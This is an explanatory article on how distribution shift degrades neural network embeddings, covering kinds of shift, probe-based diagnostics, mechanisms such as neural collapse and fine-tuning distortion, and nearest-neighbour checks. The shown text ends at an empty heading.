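# How distribution shift degrades learned representations, and what nearest-neighbour checks show about the loss

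## What is a learned representation, and what counts as a shift?

A neural network that classifies images, sounds or texts usually works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the last layer uses that vector to pick a class. The vector is the input's embedding, or learned representation, and the layers that compute it make up the encoder. The representation is called learned because training adjusts the encoder's weights over many examples until the vectors are useful for the task.

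Suppose a hospital installs a new MRI scanner. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) points out that images differ between scanners because of calibration, vendor and acquisition protocol, so a system trained on the old images would do badly on the new ones. The patients and their diseases are the same, but the encoder now receives inputs unlike its training data, and the vectors it computes may fall in regions where the last layer gives wrong answers. Researchers call the training data the *source* and the data the model receives in use the *target*. Any difference between their probability distributions is a *distribution shift*.

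### From input to embedding

An encoder h maps an input x to an embedding z = h(x). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while its embedding typically has a few hundred or a few thousand. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), the encoder should ideally keep the relevant parts of the image and drop the rest.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a representation as a mapping that turns a difference in meaning between two inputs into a simple distance between two vectors. Distances between raw pixels don't reliably reflect meaning, because shifting a photograph of a dog a few pixels sideways changes many pixel values, while a photograph of a cat on the same lawn may match the original quite closely. A representation can do better, at least in principle, because the mapping is highly non-linear. Once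 similar inputs are close together, a search for nearby vectors finds similar images, and a few labelled dogs are enough to mark out the region where other dogs will fall. But the similarity may not be the one a user cares about, such as when scans are close together because they came from the same scanner.

The classifier on top, often called the head, is usually linear. It computes one score per class from the embedding z, as Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, and predicts the class with the highest score. This divides the embedding space into regions with flat boundaries, one per class. The predictions are correct as long as the embeddings of each class stay inside that class's region.

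### Two ways to measure closeness

The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 − (a·b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a.

An embedding's nearest neighbour can depend on the distance measure. For the embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), the Euclidean distance from a to b is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and from a to c it is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so c is the nearest neighbour of a. The cosine distance from a to b is 0, because they point in the same direction, and from a to c it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, so by this measure b is the nearest neighbour.

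The disagreement comes entirely from the vectors' lengths. Dividing each vector by its own length turns both a and b into (0.6, 0.8) and c into (0.8, 0.6), and Euclidean distance then puts b first as well. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that for vectors of length one, cosine distance is always half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two give the same neighbours in the same order. Because of this relationship, *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) calls the popular belief that cosine similarity is better suited to high-dimensional data a myth.

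Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that cosine similarities can be arbitrary in linear models of the kind found in recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by 3 changes no prediction. But the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. Some training objectives do not determine this scaling, which makes the similarities arbitrary. Bouhsine accepts the result but attributes the problem to the objective rather than to cosine similarity, and recommends holding vectors to length one during training, as contrastive methods such as CLIP do, because normalising them afterwards does not undo the distortion.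 The proof for linear models does not show how serious the problem is in a deep encoder, but it is reason enough to check whether a finding about neighbours holds under a different distance measure.

### Three places where a classifier can break

The encoder can cause wrong answers on the target by mapping target dogs and target cats to the same region, where no head can tell them apart. The head can also cause them. Training may have given a large weight to a coordinate that records grass, because the source dogs stood on grass, even though other coordinates record the animal's shape. The encoder and head can also be mismatched. In that case, the target dogs and cats form two separate groups, but both groups lie on the same side of the decision boundary learned from the source.

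Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, turn part of this into arithmetic. They keep the encoder fixed and train two linear heads on its embeddings, one with labelled source data and one with labelled target data. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the source head scores 95% on the source and 70% on the target, and that the target head scores 88% on the target. The drop of 25 points then splits in two:

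- 88 − 70 = 18 points, which a new head recovers and which they call the linear head bias;
- 95 − 88 = 7 points, which it does not recover and which they call the shift sensitivity.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) relies on the same inference: if a freshly trained head succeeds where the original one fails, the embeddings must still contain the class information. The arithmetic is limited because retraining repairs both a bad head and a failed match, so the 18 points do not distinguish between them. The encoder may not be responsible for the 7 points either, since the target images may be harder to classify, for instance because they are blurrier.

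### Kinds of shift

Kouw and Loog define a domain as a space of inputs, a space of outputs and a probability distribution over both. In practice, a domain is a set of data with one origin, such as one hospital or one camera. Let p(x) be the probability of an input, p(y) the probability of a class, p(y|x) the probability of the class given the input, and p(x|y) the probability of the input given the class. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other fixed. The subscripts S and T mark source and target.

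**Covariate shift** changes the inputs but not their correct labels, so p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x) while p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

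**Label shift**, or prior shift, changes how common the classes are but not what each class looks like: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y) while p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from summer, when the disease is rare, and used in winter. The best prediction for a given X-ray can still change. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), about 30%. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), about 77%.

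**Concept shift**, or conditional shift, is a change in the relation between input and label, so that p_S(y|x) ≠ p_T(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States, so the same drink gets a different label depending on the region.

Authors disagree on how broad the last category is. Kouw and Loog reserve it for cases where p(x) stays constant. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls it semantic shift and requires only that p(y|x) change, whatever happens to p(x). It also includes the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The winter X-rays would also qualify under this definition. The narrow definitions are cleaner, but real data seldom fit them, and a new hospital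 may well bring different machines, patients and labelling habits all at once.

All of these definitions also apply to embeddings, with z in place of x, but the same change in the data can be one kind of shift in x and another in z. For example, an encoder might give huskies and wolves the same embedding. If nine in ten of these animals are huskies in the source and one in ten in the target, the probability of "husky" given that embedding falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Each photograph keeps its correct label, so p(y|x) has not changed. The covariate shift in the photographs is a concept shift in the embeddings because the encoder discarded the information that distinguishes huskies from wolves.

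### Support

The support of a distribution is, loosely, the region where its data can occur. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it as the set of points for which every neighbourhood has positive probability. Their definition applies to both raw inputs and embeddings.

Covariate shift and concept shift are hard to tell apart where the source and target supports differ. If the daytime camera never produces anything like a night image, the source distribution doesn't determine p_S(y|x) at a night image. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between source and target labelling, is arbitrary whenever it includes such points. Calling the night images a pure covariate shift is therefore an assumption that source data cannot confirm, though it is a reasonable one for pedestrians. Chen and Xia instead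 pair source points mainly with nearby target points and compare the labels within each pair, which gives a definite value even when the supports differ.

### Probes and scores

Transferability is how well an embedding learned on the source serves a task on the target. The usual test is the linear probe, which Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, describe as logistic regression on the encoder's features. The experimenter freezes the encoder, which means leaving its weights unchanged from then on, and computes embeddings z₁, …, z_B for B labelled examples. A linear classifier W then comes from minimising

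(1/B) Σ CE(y_b, W z_b),

where CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct class shrinks. In the usual practice the encoder learns from one large dataset, the probe from a second, and the score comes from held-out examples with the same distribution as the second.

A linear probe's score depends on both how much class information the embeddings contain and how easily a linear rule can extract it. A low score does not prove that the information is gone, since classes can occupy curved, interlocking regions that no flat boundary separates. Under shift, the score also depends on where the probe's training labels come from. A probe trained on source labels and scored on the target tests the encoder, the head and the match between them together, while one trained on target labels comes much closer to testing the encoder alone. A k-NN probe labels each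 embedding by a vote of its k nearest labelled neighbours, without fitting a classifier.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. For a single class, recall R is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly, and precision P is the share of predictions of that class that are right. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall over all classes. Macro-F1 is the average over classes of F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

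Label shift pulls these scores apart. Imagine a classifier with a recall of 90% on healthy patients and 60% on patients with pneumonia, applied to two groups of 100 people:

| Score | 10 of 100 have pneumonia | 50 of 100 have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The classifier's recall on each class is the same in both groups, yet accuracy falls by twelve points and macro-F1 rises. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that accuracy and macro-F1 generally depend on class proportions, while balanced accuracy, which the paper calls macro recall, does not. Balanced accuracy also has a fixed baseline, because random guessing among n classes scores 1/n on average. Some papers compute macro-F1 as above, while others average precision and recall across classes first and then combine the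 averages. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

### With or without target data

The options for handling a shift depend on what target data the developer has. In domain adaptation, the developer has target data, typically without labels, and adjusts the model to them. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) contrasts this with domain generalisation, where the developer has no target data during training and must rely on the model working on unseen domains. For example, a hospital with a week of unlabelled scans from its new scanner can attempt adaptation, while a company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals whose scans it has never seen faces generalisation. Tamang and colleagues reserve the term "transfer learning" for the easier case in which labelled target data exist, and they list some overlap between source and target inputs as an assumption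 of domain adaptation.

Unlabelled data show how p(x) has moved, but they give no direct information about p(y|x). Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data. One of their examples is a system that classifies the prognosis of flu patients as "remission" or "complications". If doctors later count more conditions as complications, the patients' records look the same as before, so no quantity of unlabelled records would reveal the change.

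## Why do representations get worse on shifted data?

A frozen encoder produces worse embeddings for target data because training fitted its weights to the source data. Researchers have described at least five ways this happens. The damage takes two forms: displacement, in which the target embeddings move away from the source embeddings but their classes stay separable, and loss of class separation, in which the target classes mix so that no realignment can separate them again.

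Suppose the embeddings of source cats lie around 1 on a number line and those of source dogs around −1, with the decision boundary at 0. If fog moves the cats to 4 and the dogs to 2, the classifier labels every foggy animal a cat, but subtracting 3 from each embedding corrects every error. If fog moves both groups to around 0, subtracting a constant can't separate them.

### Weaker signals in the later layers

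Like the linear head, each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights W and adds constants b. It then usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W amplifies vectors that point in some directions and shrinks those that point in others almost to zero. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that shifted inputs produce vectors that lie less in the amplified directions, so the vectors shrink as they pass through the network.

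Their measure is the projection ratio

‖φᵀVVᵀ‖² / ‖φ‖²,

where φ is the vector that arrives at a layer and the columns of V are the directions that W amplifies most (its top singular vectors). The ratio is the share of φ's squared length that lies in those directions. Take a layer that passes on only the first of two coordinates. A source vector (3, 1) has a ratio of 9/10, and a shifted vector (1, 3) has a ratio of 1/10. The two vectors are equally long, but the layer's response falls from 3 to 1.

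Kang and colleagues measured the ratio in a four-layer network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and in a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the ratio fell and the vectors in the later layers shrank. They saw the same trends in a ResNet-50, a larger image network, trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

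As the signal shrinks, the constants b increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues computed what a network outputs if the vector at a late layer is zero, the result was close to what they call the optimal constant solution:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i).

This is the single output f, the same for every input, that gives the lowest average loss L over the N training labels y_i. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would get 10% each. A weak signal therefore tends to produce a low-confidence prediction rather than a confident mistake.

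Predictions moved towards this constant as the shift grew, across eight image and text datasets and three loss functions. The experimenters measured the size of a shift by training a domain classifier and averaging the probability it assigned to target examples being from the target set. This score is 0.5 if the source and target sets look alike and 1 if the classifier always tells them apart. They point out that it can be high for a harmless shift, such as when the target contains only one kind of source image. The evidence from text is weaker because they kept only the shifted Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, and models are often less confident where they are wrong.

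Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial digits, which carry small changes computed to fool the classifier, produced longer vectors than the originals and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces followed the pattern when the faces were blurry, but not when they contained impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels). It predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and they suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the signal weakens only when a shift does not resemble something the weights respond to.

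Theory only partly explains this finding. For simplified deep ReLU networks, Kang and colleagues prove that training leads to weight matrices that let only a narrow set of directions through. They hypothesize that shifted inputs usually miss these directions, and their measurements support this.

Designers can use the drift towards a constant by choosing a training objective whose constant solution is a safe action. In one experiment, a model earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points, which is better than abstaining only when p exceeds 80%. Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward of each action and took the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the constant solution predicts a reward of 0.1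 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it abstains. An ordinary classifier doesn't default to abstaining, because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data.

On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the reward predictor and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on the source data. As the shift grew, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned more than the classifier, which almost never abstained. The reward predictor also came fairly close to an oracle that used target data to set its confidence threshold. Kang and colleagues don't present this as the best available method, and it reduces the harm when embeddings fail without repairing them.

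Later work has looked more closely at where shifted embeddings go in larger networks, although without repeating the projection test.

### A shared offset

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, compared clean photographs with corrupted copies of them. They used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and split the embedding of a corrupted image x̃ into four parts:

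h(x̃) = h(x) + Δ_G + Δ_c + δ.

Here h(x) is the embedding of the clean image, Δ_G is the average movement of all images, Δ_c is the additional average movement of the image's class, and δ is the remainder for the individual image. These parts were subtracted one after another, and the direction of each result was compared with that of the clean embedding. The figures come from 50,000 images with the strongest level of Gaussian noise.

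| Subtracted from the corrupted embedding | Cosine similarity to the clean embedding |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.44 |
| Shared offset Δ_G | 0.51 |
| Shared offset and class offset | 0.64 |
| Mean of the corrupted embeddings | 0.49 |

Most of the improvement comes from the shared offset. Murphy and colleagues also recorded which of the embedding's 768 coordinates changed most for each image. Under reduced contrast, fewer than 20 coordinates accounted for 95% of the images, and under every corruption, fewer than 50 accounted for 80%. This suggests that different images move in similar directions. It doesn't show that nearly all the movement is in those coordinates, because the count includes only the largest change for each image.

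Computing Δ_G requires the mean of the source embeddings, which a user of a downloaded model rarely has. Under idealised conditions, including balanced classes and training until the embeddings of each class shrink to a point, that mean is zero, so the offset equals the mean of the target embeddings. The NEO method keeps a running average of the target embeddings and subtracts it before the last layer. It needs no labels and changes no weights in the encoder. The last row of the table suggests that the approximation is good even though real networks only roughly meet the conditions.

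On ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of corruption, re-centring raised the average accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 55.6% to 59.2%, with 512 images per corruption. The gain varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2% for reduced contrast, but only from 35.3% to 37.9% for frosted-glass blur.

For Gaussian noise, accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 57.7%, which is surprisingly little given the jump in cosine similarity. This may be because the head is linear, so an offset Δ changes the scores from Wz + b to Wz + b + WΔ. If WΔ adds about the same amount to every class's score, the ranking of the classes stays the same, and removing the offset changes few predictions. Embeddings can therefore move a long way without much harm, so a large movement is poor evidence of a large loss.

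The offset seems to depend little on class. Re-centring with 50 images from a single class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than three points, and even one image raised it by 1.5 points. Offsets also tended to be similar across different kinds of noise or blur, so a correction for one can help with another.

Re-centring helped less with changes of style, raising accuracy from 59.2% to 60.3% on artistic renditions and from 45.4% to 47.2% on sketches. In a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 23.7% to 25.7%, while methods that adjust normalisation statistics throughout the network reached about 32%. At least in that network, much of the repairable damage seems to arise before the last layer, too early for a single subtraction at that layer to repair it.

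### Irrelevant features learned with useful ones

An embedding often encodes confounders along with class information, such as the scanner that produced a medical image. The usual explanation for the harm this causes is spurious correlation, as when a classifier relies on grass to recognise dogs. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that an irrelevant feature can cause harm even if it is uncorrelated with the label.

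Their theoretical model describes an image as a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the class, and background features, which are independent of the class. A two-layer ReLU network is trained to separate two classes. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After some training, a typical neuron responds to nearly all images of one class and hardly any of the other. This asymmetry contributes to the problem because gradient descent adjusts a neuron's weights only on images to which the neuron responds.

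In an invented example, a neuron responds to 90% of cat images and 10% of dog images, and a green background has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes. Cat images raise the neuron's weight on green in proportion to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and dog images lower it in proportion to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The weight therefore grows, even though green is no more common among cats than among dogs. In a linear network every neuron responds to every image, so the increase and decrease are both proportional to 0.5 and cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks avoid the effect in this setting.

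The extra weight does no harm on the source data. A cat's core features might contribute 0.6 and the background 0.5, so the neuron outputs 1.1. If the background contributes −0.7 in the target data, the sum is −0.1 and the ReLU outputs zero. The cat's shape is as clear as before, but this neuron no longer responds to it. In the theoretical model, the source error falls to nearly zero during training while the target error stays high.

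Zhang and colleagues took robust pre-trained encoders such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and trained new encoders of the same design to reproduce their embeddings of the source images. They then trained linear probes on both. The copies were about as accurate as the originals on the source data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and the originals. They did worse still on photographs from wildlife cameras and on DomainNet, a dataset of photographs, sketches and paintings of the same objects.

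Spurious correlations are a poor explanation for this result, because a copy should inherit them from CLIP and degrade about as much as CLIP does. But the experiment does not show that contamination is the cause either. The copies were trained only on source images, and many different encoders could match CLIP on those images but differ from it on others.

Other observations fit the theory more specifically. Trained neurons were much more selective for particular classes than untrained ones, but became less selective on shifted images. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders to CIFAR-10 images regardless of class, red appeared in visualisations of what the network had learned. These findings are consistent with contamination in deep networks, but the proof covers only two-layer networks with two classes and a background that changes sign in the target.

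Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pre-training helps because it stores background features in a linear form, where they interfere less with other features. Later research bears on this only indirectly. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) continued pre-training the language model BERT on seven specialised collections of text and tested the embeddings on nine tasks. Some collections improved the embeddings and others made them worse. Probe performance tended to improve more when the collection contained a larger share of the target's word sequences (correlation 0.74). In models of this size, then, extra data help mainly when they resemble the target, but this doesn't settle whether background features become linear.

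### Information that the source task did not need

Keeping poodles apart from terriers doesn't help a network separate cats from dogs. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme case in 2020 and named it neural collapse. If training continues after the training error is close to zero, the embeddings of each class contract towards a single point, and these points end up equally far from one another. At full collapse, every dog image in the source data has the same embedding, so no probe could recover the dog's breed from it.

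Contraction helps with the source task, which creates a conflict between source accuracy and transfer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different loss functions, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total,

where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average over all images. If these are 0.2 and 0.5, R² is 0.6. They then froze the encoders and trained linear and k-NN probes on eight other datasets. The table shows four of the losses, with results for a dataset of foods and one of car models.

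| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Foods, linear probe | Cars, linear probe | Cars, k-NN probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 28.9% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 27.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 19.0% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 9.1% |

Models trained with the standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, were the least accurate on ImageNet but transferred best. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

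Different losses could differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but R² rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This makes it hard to attribute the poor transfer to source accuracy or the type of loss.

The finding has limits. The losses mainly changed the last few layers, and when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on the new datasets, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses. Greater separation can also help if the new task uses the same classes. When they trained a new head on a small set of ImageNet images, the encoders with more separation did better. On shifted images of the original classes, the losses differed much less than on new tasks. Discarded information therefore better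 explains why an encoder can't tell car models apart than why one fails to recognise a dog in fog.

More recent work tries to control the degree of collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan reported in 2025 that doing so improves both transfer and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Murphy and colleagues measured collapse in three publicly available vision transformers. The networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on a measure of variation within classes that would be zero under full collapse. Ordinary encoders evidently keep a good deal of the detail that their source task did not require, though this may not be the detail a new task needs.

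### Distortion by fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a pre-trained encoder, meaning that they continue to train all its weights on their own source data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that this can damage a good encoder.

A small linear example shows how a representation can get worse on shifted data. The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The encoder computes a one-number embedding, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pre-training has produced b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is ideal because a head with v = 2 would then be right for every input. The head starts at v = 0. All source examples lie along the first axis. One is the input (1, 0), whose correct answer is 2.

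Linear probing changes only v, which reaches 2. The model is then correct on all inputs, including those along the second axis, which were not in its training data.

Fine-tuning changes b₁, b₂ and v together to reduce the squared error (vb₁ − 2)². The slopes of this error are

- 2(vb₁ − 2)b₁ for v,
- 2(vb₁ − 2)v for b₁,
- 0 for b₂, because x₂ is zero in the source.

So b₂ stays at 1 while v and b₁ grow. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, and training stops when the source output vb₁ reaches the correct value of 2. Solving these two equations gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. But for the input (0, 1), the model now outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because the head adapted to the changed source embeddings while the embedding of (0, 1) stayed the same.

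If the developer first trains the head alone and then fine-tunes everything, v begins the second stage at 2. The error is already zero, so nothing moves. Kumar and colleagues tested this two-stage recipe and the other two methods on ten shifts between image datasets. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Source | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
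| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are close replicas of the source, where the theory predicts no advantage. DomainNet contributes heavily to the average gap, with fine-tuning scoring 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Without it, linear probing still leads by 5.0 points on average, down from 6.9. Stopping fine-tuning early didn't close the gap, even when the experimenters chose the stopping point using the shifted data.

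The direct evidence for distortion is less clear than the accuracies. On a dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved source embeddings by 0.0188 on average and shifted embeddings by 0.0167. In the linear example, only the source embeddings move. Here the shifted embeddings moved almost 90% as far, because nearly every weight in a deep network affects nearly every input. The example therefore predicts the direction of the difference but exaggerates its size. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both movements by more than a factor of ten.

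The advantage of linear probing also depends on the quality of the pre-trained encoder. With a weaker one, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animals and linear probing 66%. Fine-tuning led by more in later tests on DomainNet. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, took a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million labelled images, trained it on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. Full fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy on the unseen styles, 73%, and linear probing the lowest, 61%. Five methods that update only a small set of weights inside the network did about as well as full fine-tuning. One likely reason is that features learned from photographs suit quick doodles and infographics poorly, so freezing them lowers accuracy more than distorting them does.

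Other recent results are consistent with those of Kumar and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) examines systems in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data and then adapt it locally. Stronger feature distortion accompanied a larger drop in performance across all clients, and probing before fine-tuning reduced both. *FACT* (2026) considers developers who can label only a few selected examples, and finds that linear probing works better than full fine-tuning in most cases.

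Researchers are still looking for ways to fine-tune without the damage. One approach is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses this approach for comparison. In the same comparison, standard fine-tuning of CLIP scores 81.3% on ImageNet and averages 59.1% on the shifted test sets. Some of that gap may exist because the shifted images are harder.

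These results suggest that freezing the encoder is safer when its features already suit the target and the shift is large. If the features are poor, updating them is worth the distortion. Training the head before fine-tuning takes little extra compute, and it did at least as well as plain fine-tuning on all ten shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested.

### Which mechanisms displace and which destroy

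Only two of the five mechanisms always cause a single form of damage. A shared offset causes only displacement, because it moves all classes alike and leaves their arrangement intact. Information that the encoder discarded causes only a loss of class separation, because the classes of the new task then share embeddings. The other three can cause either form, depending on how far the data shifts and which directions the target data occupies.

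| Mechanism | Displacement if | Loss of class separation if |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker signal | differences between classes shrink but survive | differences between classes lie in directions that the weights cancel |
| Shared offset | always | never by itself |
| Contamination | the background moves all classes by the same amount | a ReLU then sets different classes to zero |
| Discarded information | never by itself | the target task needs distinctions that the source task did not |
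| Distortion by fine-tuning | the target lies only in directions that fine-tuning left alone | the target mixes changed and unchanged directions |

The linear example illustrates the last row. If every target input lies on the second axis, a new head with v = 2 makes all predictions correct again. But suppose the target contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1.6). Their correct answers are 2 and 3.2, and the pre-trained encoder gave them embeddings 1 and 1.6. After fine-tuning, both have the embedding 1.6, so no head can give them different answers.

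By definition, any one pair of classes can suffer only one of the two forms of damage, but a whole dataset can easily suffer both, with some pairs merely displaced and others mixed. The mechanisms can also contribute to one another. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a changed background lowers the input to many neurons at once, which would produce the kind of shrinking vectors that Kang and colleagues measured. The two papers may describe one process at different scales, though neither tests this. Neural collapse has opposite effects on the two forms of damage. It brings the mean of the source embeddings closer to zero, which makes an offset easier to remove, but it also erases the detail that a new task may need.

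After re-centring, the vision transformer still misclassified 62% of the images with glass blur, and the partial improvement doesn't show why. Some of those errors may come from classes that moved in different directions, which a better realignment could fix, and others from classes that now overlap. Labelled target examples help to distinguish these causes, either by retraining the head, as Shi and colleagues did, or by taking a vote among labelled neighbours.

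## What can nearest-neighbour checks reveal about the loss?

A nearest-neighbour check finds the known embeddings closest to a given one. It trains no classifier, so the result depends on how the encoder arranged the data, not on a boundary learned from the source data. Different checks draw the neighbours from different data, and comparing their results can distinguish a shift in the embeddings' position from a loss of class separation.

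### The k-NN algorithm

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN, starts from a gallery of embeddings z₁, …, z_n whose classes y₁, …, y_n are known. It classifies a new embedding z in three steps:

1. Compute the distance from z to every embedding in the gallery.
2. Keep the k closest ones, N_k(z).
3. Predict the most common class among them,

ŷ(z) = argmax_c Σ_{i ∈ N_k(z)} 1[y_i = c],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If k is 5 and the neighbours are three dogs and two cats, the prediction is "dog".

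A k-NN probe applies this rule to a frozen encoder and reports the share of correct predictions. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (Niaz, Alper and colleagues, 2026) followed a typical protocol on photographs of cuneiform, a script of wedge marks pressed into clay. It scaled every embedding to length one, ranked neighbours by cosine similarity and repeated the vote for k = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Other researchers give closer neighbours more weight. *Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) tuned both k and the strength of this weighting for each model and dataset.

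### Four checks

In the table, t is a target embedding, and "majority" means the k-NN prediction.

| Check | Formula | Data needed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source vote | share of target points with majority class in N_k(t) = true class, neighbours from the source | labelled source; target labels for scoring | Does the source's arrangement still work on the target? |
| Target vote | the same, with neighbours from the rest of the target | labelled target | Are the target's classes still separate? |
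| Own-domain share | (1/nk) Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ N_k(i)} 1[d_j = d_i], over all n points pooled, where d_i is the domain of point i | unlabelled source and target | Do source and target occupy the same regions? |
| Source distance | r_k(t) = distance from t to its k-th nearest source point | unlabelled source and a single target input | Is this input unlike the source? |

The gap between the two votes can be interpreted like the gap between Shi and colleagues' source-trained and target-trained heads. If both votes are inaccurate, the target classes may have mixed, the target inputs may be harder to classify, or there may be too few labelled target points. A fair reference is the same vote within the source data, using the same number of points.

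Niaz and colleagues ran source votes between historical periods, counting only signs that both periods share. With k = 10, a gallery of Old Babylonian signs gave 6.9% accuracy on Middle Babylonian ones, and the reverse gave 7.5%. Votes between Old Babylonian and the later Neo-Assyrian signs reached 5.0% and 6.2%, less than half a percentage point above the accuracy of always predicting the gallery's most common sign. Without a target vote inside each period, these figures don't show whether the later signs only moved or lost their separation. The signs changed shape so much between periods that little of the old arrangement could be expected to work.

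### A worked example

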